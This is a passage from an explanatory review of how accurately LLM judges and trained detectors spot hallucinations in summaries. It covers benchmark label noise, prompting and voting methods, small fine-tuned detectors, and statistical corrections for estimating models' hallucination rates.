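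The audit shows that annotators pass some summaries that contain an error, but they may be overlooking errors rather than averaging. An annotator who tries to apply the strict rule but overlooks each error 40% of the time would pass 40% of the summaries with one error and only 6% of those with three. That annotator would appear to forgive small faults. Bao and colleagues thought their own annotators had overlooked errors when they worked alone.

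A stricter judge can score lower. Suppose that 100 summaries have three sentences each: 60 have no errors, 25 have one bad sentence, and 15 have two or three. Annotators who go by their general impression label the first two groups, 85 summaries in all, as faithful. A judge that catches every error flags 40 summaries, including 25 that the annotators labeled faithful.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on the annotators' labels | Balanced accuracy under the strict rule |
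|---|---|---|
| Flags a summary with any error | 85% | 100% |
| Flags a summary only if most sentences are wrong | 100% | 69% |

The lenient judge would rank first on a leaderboard based on these labels, even though it misses 25 of the 40 hallucinated summaries. FaithBench should have less of this problem, because a summary counted as hallucinated if even one annotator objected to any part of it.

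More reliable labels are possible. For the SummEdits benchmark, Laban and colleagues had an annotator check one summary carefully against its document and then judge many small edits to it, such as "limited" changed to "abundant." Someone who already knows the document can judge an edit quickly. Agreement between annotators was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4, the best model the team tested in 2023, scored 8% below their estimate of human performance. Because the labels were so consistent, most of that gap was probably due to GPT-4's mistakes.

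### Is there a limit in principle?

Some disagreements would remain even if annotators never made a mistake, because the text does not always make clear whether a summary is consistent. In a dataset of dialogue summaries that Laban and colleagues examined, three people had rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5. GPT-4 judged as consistent 88% of the summaries with the highest average ratings, about half of those rated around 3.5 to 4, and 2% of those with the lowest. A benchmark that converts such ratings into yes-or-no labels has to choose a cutoff somewhere in the middle, and a sensible judge may choose a different one.

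If readers split evenly on a share *q* of the items, a detector can be expected to match the next reader's label at most 1 − *q*/2 of the time. If *q* is the 9.1% of items that Seo and colleagues found ambiguous, the limit is about 95%. A better model cannot raise this limit, but a benchmark can avoid the problem by giving unclear cases their own label, as VeriGray does.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a result that sounds much broader. They use "hallucination" to mean a false statement about the world. Their mathematical model has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. One of these sets, K, describes the real world, but the detector doesn't know which one. A separate set, G, contains everything a language model can output.

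The detector receives the true statements in K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the possible worlds. After each step, it must guess whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if every guess after some finite number of steps is right.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed at this if and only if a learner could work out from true statements alone which world is real. The computer scientist Dana Angluin had already shown in 1980 that few lists of worlds allow this.

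For example, suppose statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them or only finitely many are true. The language model can output all of them, so it hallucinates unless all are true. An adversary shows the detector statements 1 to 3 repeatedly. If only those three are true, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually answer "hallucinates." Once it does, the adversary adds statement 4 and repeats the first four until the detector gives that answer again, then adds statement 5, and continues this way forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector keeps answering that it does. True examples alone can't show that a missing statement is false, because it may not have come up yet.

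(The paper's own example uses the multiples of each whole number, and it is mistaken. A learner can identify the right set by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

The paper's other main theorem is that a detector can succeed for any list of worlds if it is eventually given every possible statement, each correctly labeled true or false. The detector answers "no hallucination" until it receives a statement labeled false that the model can output. The theorem does not specify how long this takes, and the detector can never establish that a "no hallucination" answer is final.

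Both theorems concern everything a model could ever output, with no prompt and no source document. Detection is hard in that setting because the detector must infer the truth from examples. A judge of a summary has the source and only needs to decide whether it supports that one summary, a task that neither theorem addresses. Karbasi and colleagues believe their results extend to models that respond to prompts, but they leave the proof to future work.

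If each pair of source and summary is treated as a "statement," with the faithful pairs as the true ones, the impossibility result applies only to a detector that has learned from faithful pairs alone. HHEM and MiniCheck learned from examples of both kinds, and a model judge also gets a definition of consistency in its prompt. Besides, if the definition is fixed and the texts have a maximum length, the number of possible pairs is finite, so a perfect detector exists in principle, even if only as an enormous table of correct answers. The theorems don't explain why GPT-4o would miss a changed date in a passage of 184 words.

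## What makes a judge more accurate?

Showing the judge how people had labeled other summaries of the same article produced the biggest improvement on FaithBench, raising GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 66% to almost 80%. A few general examples also helped nearly every model, and training made a small model about as accurate as GPT-5.2. The evidence is mixed for checking claims one at a time and for taking a vote among several judges.

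### Labeled summaries of the same article

FaithJudge, a method by Tamber and colleagues, takes advantage of the ten labeled summaries that FaithBench has for every article. To test it on one summary, the researchers:

1. gave the judge the article and the other nine summaries
2. added the annotators' work on those nine: the words they had marked, the related parts of the article, and the labels (unwanted, questionable or benign)
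3. asked for a verdict on the tenth summary, without showing its annotations
4. compared the verdict with the label that most annotators had given.

The table compares FaithJudge with the better of two ordinary prompts, JSON and step-by-step, which had each model judge whole summaries without examples. Both columns give balanced accuracy and leave out the questionable and benign summaries.

| Judge | Without examples | FaithJudge |
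|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 58.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.4% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The score for o3-mini comes from 396 summaries with an unwanted hallucination and 203 consistent ones. It flagged 322 of the 396 and passed 176 of the 203:

sensitivity = 322 ÷ 396 = 81.3%

specificity = 176 ÷ 203 = 86.7%

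balanced accuracy = (81.3% + 86.7%) ÷ 2 = 84.0%

o3-mini did little better than chance on the unclear cases. It flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and passed 50 of the 84 benign ones. If questionable summaries count as hallucinated and benign ones as faithful, as in the tests by Bao and colleagues, its balanced accuracy falls to 78%. That is 16 percentage points above the best detector in those tests, although the two papers combine the annotators' labels differently.

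With FaithJudge, GPT-4o missed far fewer hallucinations but wrongly flagged about a third of the consistent summaries. Without examples, it had flagged about 37% of the hallucinated summaries and passed at least 95% of the consistent ones. Its macro-F1 with FaithJudge was 81.1%, and solving the same equations as before gives a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 65%. A newspaper that wanted few false alarms might therefore prefer o3-mini, which also scored higher.

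The examples could help by showing the judge how strict the annotators were and which parts of an article summarizers get wrong. If another summary of the *Poseidon* passage also mentioned a "production budget," for instance, the annotators' mark on that phrase would almost give the judge the answer. Testing FaithJudge only on errors that none of the other nine summaries contain would show how much it relies on such repetition.

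Tamber and colleagues also tried the method on RAGTruth, which contains six models' responses to each source. The method raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on business descriptions.

FaithJudge's main limit is that it needs people to have already annotated other summaries of the same article. At least two people read each FaithBench summary, so nine annotated summaries require at least 18 careful readings. Using fewer examples saves work, but Tamber and colleagues found that it lowered sensitivity. Anyone with a single summary of a new article would do better to check it themselves. The method makes more sense for testing many models on a fixed set of articles, which is how Vectara uses it.

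### Examples that work for any article

Seo and colleagues tested nine examples that a judge can reuse with any document, three each of supported, unsupported and contradicted statements. They took the examples from training data that did not overlap with the test, had language models write out the reasoning, and then checked and edited it.

The examples improved 11 of 12 models on ClearFacts, the benchmark with corrected labels. The exception seems to have been Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already scored highest when Seo and colleagues ranked models without examples. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the others.

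| Judge | Without examples | With nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |

The choice of examples mattered little. With four other sets built the same way, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4. In 2023, Luo and colleagues found that ChatGPT's results were much more sensitive to the examples, but they used an older model.

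Rechecking the disputed labels probably did not produce GPT-4o's four-point gain from examples. GPT-4o helped choose which labels to recheck, but it did so without examples, so any resulting bias should have favored its score without them.

As with FaithJudge, the examples made GPT-4o stricter. Without them, it accepted between 83% and 91% of each of the four main types of ambiguous statement in GrayFacts. With them, it accepted between 56% and 67%. These statements have no agreed right answer, so accepting fewer of them is not in itself an improvement. But when GPT-4o errs, it is usually by accepting too much, and the examples also made it more accurate on the clear cases.

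The gains varied by subject. GPT-4o improved by seven points on claims that require combining facts from several documents, but by only about one point on a set with many tables and unusual formats. On scientific claims, its score fell by roughly four points. Still, nine general examples take far less work than nine annotated summaries of every article, because a team writes them once and afterwards only has to run a longer prompt.

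### Checking one claim at a time

A single error is easy to miss when the text around it is correct. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason for checking claims separately. Its system, HallDetect, copies each claim word for word so that the model splitting the text into claims can't correct them.

Results on FaithBench conflict on whether GPT-4o is more accurate when it checks claims separately. In the original tests, it scored 62% when RAGAS had it check a list of claims and 56% when it judged whole summaries with a simple prompt. When Tamber and colleagues repeated the comparison with clearer labels and other prompts, GPT-4o scored about the same both ways, with 65.3% using the RAGAS prompt and 65.9% judging whole summaries with the JSON prompt. Among the GPT-4o methods, claim-wise checking came first only on macro-F1,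 where HHEM-2.1-Open had the best score overall.

Across FaithBench, AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it judged summaries claim by claim, and 76.6% or 77.4%, depending on the prompt, when it judged them whole. The table separates FaithBench from the three collections of ordinary summaries and compares the RAGAS and JSON prompts for GPT-4o and o3-mini.

| Detector | FaithBench, whole | FaithBench, by claim | Other three, whole | Other three, by claim |
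|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 65.3% | 80.2% | 75.6% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 55.7% | 60.1% | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 66.7% | 70.1% | 67.3% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 55.0% | 61.6% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| AlignScore-large | 50.3% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 66.0% |

All seven fine-tuned detectors that Tamber and colleagues tested scored 4 to 14 points higher on FaithBench when they checked summaries claim by claim. On the other collections, claim-by-claim checking raised the average scores of three detectors and lowered those of the other four.

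Checking each claim separately probably makes a detector flag more summaries because a summary with eight claims gives it eight chances to flag something. The published scores imply that HHEM-2.1-Open flagged about 8% of FaithBench's hallucinated summaries when it judged them whole and about 60% when it judged them claim by claim. The share of consistent summaries it passed fell from about 97% to 74%. The gain outweighs the loss for a detector that otherwise rarely flags anything.

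GPT-4o had less to gain from checking summaries claim by claim. On FaithBench, doing so raised its sensitivity from about 37% to 46% but lowered its specificity from about 95% to 85%, leaving its balanced accuracy nearly unchanged. On each of the other three collections, its balanced accuracy was at least 76% when it judged summaries whole, so it must already have caught more than half of the hallucinated ones. Extra false alarms there could easily outweigh the few additional hallucinations it caught.

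The prompts may also explain part of the conflict. The simple prompt in the original tests was weak for GPT-4o, which made RAGAS look better by comparison. Splitting claims can also go wrong. *CLATTER* (2025), which tests a method where the model also finds evidence for each part of a claim, warns that very fine splitting can drop or invent information, while coarse splitting leaves claims that are hard to check. In its tests, splitting alone brought only a limited improvement, and the larger gain came from combining it with the search for evidence.

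Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in their 12 datasets into smaller facts, but no detector's average changed by more than half a point. GPT-4o's average rose from 76.1 to 76.6, and GPT-5.2's fell from 86.1 to 85.9. Most of the inputs were already short, so there was little to split.

Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared splitting an answer into claims with judging it as a whole, using a single prompt for each approach and similarly detailed instructions. The judges decided whether short answers agreed with a reference answer. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting was as accurate or more accurate for all four judges, by at most about three points, and used slightly fewer tokens. When the faulty answers were merely incomplete, splitting was less accurate for all four judges, by 7 to 16 points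 on one dataset and 2 to 7 on another, because checking the claims in an answer does not reveal what is missing. A summary can leave things out and still be faithful, so the test with misconceptions is closer to hallucination detection.

### Voting among judges

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

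FaithJudge's results fell well short of this. A vote among GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 80.7%, about one point above GPT-4o alone. Adding o3-mini, the best judge, lowered the vote's score to 80.2%, almost four points below o3-mini alone.

Part of the problem was that Tamber and colleagues counted a two-to-two split among the four judges as a hallucination. The published scores imply that the four judges together flagged about 92% of the hallucinated summaries but passed only about 69% of the consistent ones, while o3-mini alone passed 87% of the consistent ones.

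A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single judge when the judges differ in ability. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time, even if their mistakes are independent.

Voting worked better in a separate test, where Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge with three judges that had similar scores (o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick). The FaithBench scores in this test count both questionable and benign summaries as hallucinated, which makes them lower than the earlier ones.

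| Task | Weakest judge | Best judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 82.7% | 84.9% | 88.0% |
| FaithBench summaries | 75.5% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| RAGTruth business descriptions | 80.6% | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| RAGTruth answers | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.8% |

The two largest gains came where the judges' scores were closest. But three judges cost roughly three times as much as one, so Tamber and colleagues kept o3-mini as the only judge.

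Similar scores are not enough if the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 items from MNLI, the dataset about whether one text implies another. The correct answer for each item was the most common choice among 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

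effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The panel's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

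Models from different companies still made correlated errors. GPT-4o's errors correlated more strongly with Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.59) than with those of GPT-4o-mini (0.44), another OpenAI model. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge. A company without labeled data might choose a worse one, a risk that voting would protect against.

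A majority vote also can't fix a weakness that all the judges share. Suppose three independent judges each flag 37% of hallucinated summaries and pass 95% of faithful ones, roughly as GPT-4o did on FaithBench without examples. The majority would flag only 31% of the hallucinated summaries, because at least two judges must flag the same summary.

Flagging a summary if any of the three judges flags it would raise sensitivity to 75% and lower specificity to 86%, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. Real judges would gain less, since they tend to miss the same errors. But for judges that pass too many summaries, this rule is a better starting point than a majority vote.

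### Training a small detector

Training can make a judge much more accurate. Si and colleagues built FaithLens, their 8-billion-parameter detector, by training Llama-3.1-8B. The original model averaged a macro-F1 of 56.3 over the 12 datasets, and FaithLens averaged 86.4, ten points above GPT-4o.

The researchers started with public examples of documents and claims that already had labels. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, write its reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict for each claim. Three filters then removed poor examples:

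- The verdict had to match the existing label.
- The explanation had to make the untrained Llama model more confident in the correct label.
- The example had to help the untrained model with at least half of a varied set of other cases.

The second filter removes explanations that sound good but add nothing. The third keeps easy or similar cases from filling up the training set. Si and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the remaining examples and then used reinforcement learning, during which the model produced several answers for each claim and training made the better ones more likely. An answer got one point for a correct verdict, another if its explanation led an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict, and a third for following the required format.

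| Version | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 56.3 |
| Trained directly on all 52,000 examples | 79.1 |
| FaithLens without the filters | 81.2 |
| FaithLens without reinforcement learning | 82.6 |
| FaithLens without the reward for explanations | 85.7 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on labeled examples. The filters and reinforcement learning added about seven more points, and the filters also cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. The reward for explanations had little effect on the verdicts, but it raised GPT-4.1's rating of the explanations from 84.7 to 90.4 out of 100. When people compared 120 explanations by FaithLens and GPT-4o, they found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, but they found GPT-4o's slightly more readable.

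Seo and colleagues also found that training data affects a judge's accuracy. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on 57,000 existing examples and another on the same examples plus 25,000 synthetic ones that required combining facts from several documents. Adding the synthetic examples raised macro-F1 on ClearFacts from 81.1 to 83.8, mostly by improving scores on the two datasets that need complex reasoning.

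Training a small detector costs more upfront than writing a prompt, but the detector is then much cheaper to run. FaithLens is slower than other detectors of its size because it writes out its reasoning and an explanation before the verdict. Its scores on single claims also don't show how well it would do on whole FaithBench summaries, where other fine-tuned detectors did poorly.

### Reading a judge's internal state

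A judge's score may leave out information that the model encodes internally. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the 1,600 summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency, which measures whether a summary contradicts its source, is the closest of the four to faithfulness.

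The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a rating. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity into a small number of active "features." For each criterion, they picked the 42 to 87 features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated highly, or on those rated poorly. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' ratings from these features, and tested it on the other 320.

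The table shows how well the judges' own ratings and the probes' predictions agreed with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. A negative value means more disagreement than expected by chance.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, own rating | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, own rating | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
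| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better than the judges' own verdicts in seven of eight cases, all except Gemma 3 on consistency. For Qwen 3.5, the probe improved agreement on consistency by 0.16. Because the study covered only two models and their results on consistency were opposite, it does not establish that probes would detect hallucinations better.

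The large gains on fluency may come more from the prompt than from hidden knowledge. The instructions asked for text without formatting problems, but all the summaries in SummEval are in lowercase. The judges may therefore have marked down summaries that the experts considered fluent, and the probe could learn to correct for this from the experts' ratings.

The probes also had the advantage of learning from 1,280 expert ratings, while the judges received none. To check the effect of this, Haldar and colleagues trained another probe on the judges' rating output. This probe agreed with the experts better than the raw ratings did, but less well than the probe trained on internal features, so some of the useful information seems to be missing from the rating.

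The probes might do worse on new articles, because different summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and test sets. Haldar and colleagues recommend using the probes to diagnose a judge, not to replace its score. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which OpenAI does not offer for GPT-4o.

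## Can an error-prone judge still measure hallucination rates and rank models?

A judge's estimates of hallucination rates are often far from the true rates, even though some of its mistakes cancel out. People can correct an estimate by labeling a sample of the model's summaries, but a judge as weak as GPT-4o was on FaithBench adds almost no information beyond those labels. Rankings are more reliable than rates, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's summaries.

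### When the mistakes cancel

A leaderboard reports the share of a model's summaries that a detector flags, so a missed hallucination does no harm if a false alarm elsewhere makes up for it. The flagged share depends on the true rate and on the detector's sensitivity and specificity:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With FaithJudge, o3-mini had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 86.7%. If 416 of 1,000 summaries contain hallucinations, a judge with these rates misses 78 of them and wrongly flags 78 others, so the share it flags matches the true rate. If only 100 contain hallucinations, it misses 19 and wrongly flags 120, so it flags 20% of the summaries instead of 10%. If 700 do, it flags 61% instead of 70%.

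Ranking models is easier than measuring their hallucination rates. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and the two add up to more than 100%, a model that hallucinates more will get more flags on average. But the judge's errors shrink the gaps between models. The judge above would shrink a true gap of 5 points to 3.4 points. A judge with a sensitivity of 16% and a specificity of 96%, like GPT-4o on FaithBench, would shrink it to 0.6 points. If that judge wrongly flagged one model's faithful summaries one percentage point more often than another's, it could rank the two models in the wrong order.

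### Estimated rates on 11 datasets

Godbole and Jia compared detectors' estimates with human labels on 11 datasets of summaries, answers and other claims. They split one dataset, RAGTruth, into four parts, which makes 14 sets in all. The five detectors were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck.

The two best detectors, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck, both had an average balanced accuracy of about 77%, but they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one detector were flagged by both. A developer who reads flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the detector.

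The estimated rates differed even more. The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one unsupported claim for each of six models that summarized the interviews in TofuEval.

| Summarizer | Human labels | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38.1% | 22.9% | 35.2% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 41.9% | 26.7% | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| Model C | 39.4% | 26.9% | 29.8% | 58.7% |
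| Model D | 37.5% | 25.0% | 34.6% | 60.6% |
| Model E | 38.5% | 25.0% | 30.8% | 63.5% |
| "Model-Extra" | 49.0% | 19.2% | 40.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had almost the same balanced accuracy on individual claims, at 68.5% and 68.8%. But GPT-4 Turbo's hallucination rates for whole summaries were 12.5 to 29.8 percentage points too low, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa's were 19.2 to 29.8 points too high. GPT-4 Turbo was furthest off on the model that people found had the highest rate, which it ranked as having the lowest.

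On single claims, GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were at most 12.9 points too low. The error was larger for whole summaries because GPT-4 Turbo's few false alarms on the interviews did little to offset the claims it missed.

On TofuEval's meetings, the same judge's estimates for single claims were within four points of the human labels for every model. It caught 70% of the unsupported claims there but only 41% in the interviews, so a good result on one collection doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

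To test rankings, Godbole and Jia checked which pairs of models had statistically significant differences according to the human labels and according to each detector. On the sets with at least six models, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26% of pairs on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck on 20%. The detectors either found significant differences where the human labels showed none or missed differences that the labels showed. No detector found a significant difference in the opposite direction from one in the human labels. On the interviews, GPT-4 Turbo found significant differences in 5 of 15 pairs, although the human labels showed none. On the meetings, it missed three of the five significant differences in the human labels.

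### Copied and paraphrased text

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it compares. Godbole and Jia measured each claim's overlap with the document as the share of its adjacent word pairs that also appear there. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They often miss a single wrong word in a copied sentence. They also rejected more of the supported claims with little overlap, which are faithful paraphrases.

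A detector that flags paraphrased summaries more readily than copied ones favors models that copy. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 10% of their summaries, but one copies from the source and the other paraphrases. For the copying model, the detector catches half of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones, so it flags 9.5% overall. For the paraphrasing model, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 15%, so it flags 21.5%. The paraphrasing model would appear to hallucinate more than twice as often.

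The numbers in this example are invented, but Godbole and Jia found a real gap between small and large models on RAGTruth's recent news articles. GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among the small models by 7.3 points and the lowest among the large models by only 0.8. Godbole and Jia did not test whether paraphrasing caused the gap.

### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction, which rearranges the formula for the flagged rate:

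true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. If o3-mini with FaithJudge flags 20% of a model's summaries, the corrected rate is about half of that:

(0.20 + 0.867 − 1) ÷ (0.813 + 0.867 − 1) = 0.067 ÷ 0.680 = 9.9%

Dividing by 0.68 makes any error in the flagged rate about 1.5 times as large. The judge with a sensitivity of 16% and a specificity of 96% flags 4% of summaries when none are hallucinated and only 16% when all of them are, so its divisor is 0.12, which multiplies errors about eightfold. An increase in its flagged rate from 5% to 7% would raise the estimated true rate from 8% to 25%. If it flagged 6% of 1,000 summaries, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4% and 29% because of sampling error alone.

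Sensitivity and specificity are uncertain too, because researchers estimate them from a limited number of human-labeled summaries, called a calibration set. Lee and colleagues add up the sources of uncertainty. Let *f* be the flagged rate among *n* summaries, *r* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *p* the specificity, and let the calibration set contain *a* hallucinated and *b* faithful summaries. Then:

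variance of *r* ≈ [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *r*)²*p*(1 − *p*)/*b*] ÷ (*s* + *p* − 1)²

The figures for o3-mini come from 396 hallucinated and 203 faithful summaries. If it flagged 20% of 1,000 new summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the true hallucination rate would run from about 3% to 17%. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from the 203 faithful summaries, so labeling more of those would narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to find the best mix of hallucinated and faithful summaries before labeling the rest.

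It may be better to skip the judge and have people count the hallucinations in a random sample of the model's summaries. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues implies that its corrected estimate can be more precise than a direct count only if both are above about 85%, and that threshold applies only when around half of the responses are bad. When 10% are bad, the threshold is about 93%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

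### Sharing labels between models

The correction looks more attractive when one calibration set can serve many models. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this set can contain a much larger share of hallucinations than the summaries under test. But the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on those summaries, and the bias toward copied text makes that doubtful.

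Godbole and Jia estimated Bespoke-MiniCheck's error rates on one model's RAGTruth responses, then used them to correct the measured hallucination rates of the other five models. The table gives the average distance from the true rate, in percentage points.

| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Rate correction | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
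| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four parts. It did especially badly when the calibration set came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hallucinated least and so provided few examples for estimating sensitivity. With that calibration set, the average error on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 66 points.

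Tuning the threshold worked better. The researchers chose the threshold that brought the flagged rate on the calibration set closest to the true rate, which requires a detector that returns a score. When they instead chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the estimates on all four parts were worse than with no tuning.

A correction can do just as much harm when it uses error rates measured on a different collection. On the TofuEval interviews, GPT-4 Turbo flagged about 11% of claims, while annotators found about 20% unsupported. The formula gives 20% with the judge's error rates from the interviews, but only 5% with its error rates from the meetings, which is further from the annotators' figure than the uncorrected 11%.

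Correcting the judge's errors with a shared calibration set can also rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

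The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 109% on Gemma's answers, compared with 138% on Qwen's. Using a separate calibration set for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to rank the two models.

### Prediction-powered inference

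A small number of human labels gives an imprecise estimate of the hallucination rate, and a judge alone gives a biased one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to combine human labels with the judge's. One corrects for the judge's error rates, as above. The other is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample.

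Suppose a model has written 5,000 summaries and people label a random 200. They find hallucinations in 11% of these. The judge flags 22% of the 200 but only 20% of all 5,000, so the sample probably contains slightly more hallucinations than the rest. The estimate is:

estimated rate = human-labeled rate + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

In the original method, λ is 1, which gives an estimate of 9%. A later version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a judge as accurate as o3-mini with FaithJudge, λ would be about 0.4 here, which gives an estimate of 10.2%. As a judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, which is much safer than dividing by a number close to zero.

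Combining a judge's verdicts with human labels makes the estimated hallucination rate modestly more precise. If the true rate is 10%, adding verdicts on a very large number of summaries from a judge like o3-mini with FaithJudge would make an estimate based on 200 human labels about as precise as one based on 270 human labels alone. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 16% and a specificity of 96%, the equivalent would be about 205 labels.

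Prediction-powered inference also needs a representative sample of each model's own summaries. Lee and colleagues found that it gives biased rates when the share of bad responses in the labeled set differs from the share in the test set. A leaderboard would therefore need new labels for every model it adds. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

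Most versions of the method assume that the choice of items for human labeling doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) drops this assumption, so researchers can choose which models to compare next as the results come in. Whatever the method, Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when either rate is low or differs between models.

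### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara doesn't correct the hallucination rates on its leaderboard for its detector's mistakes. The first version of the leaderboard used the original HHEM as its detector, then later versions of HHEM, and covered more than 130 models by 2025. In late 2025, Vectara introduced a larger, unpublished set of articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. The detector is now a commercial version of HHEM, identified as HHEM-2.3 in DEV.co's profile of the project, which lists the last update as May 11, 2026.

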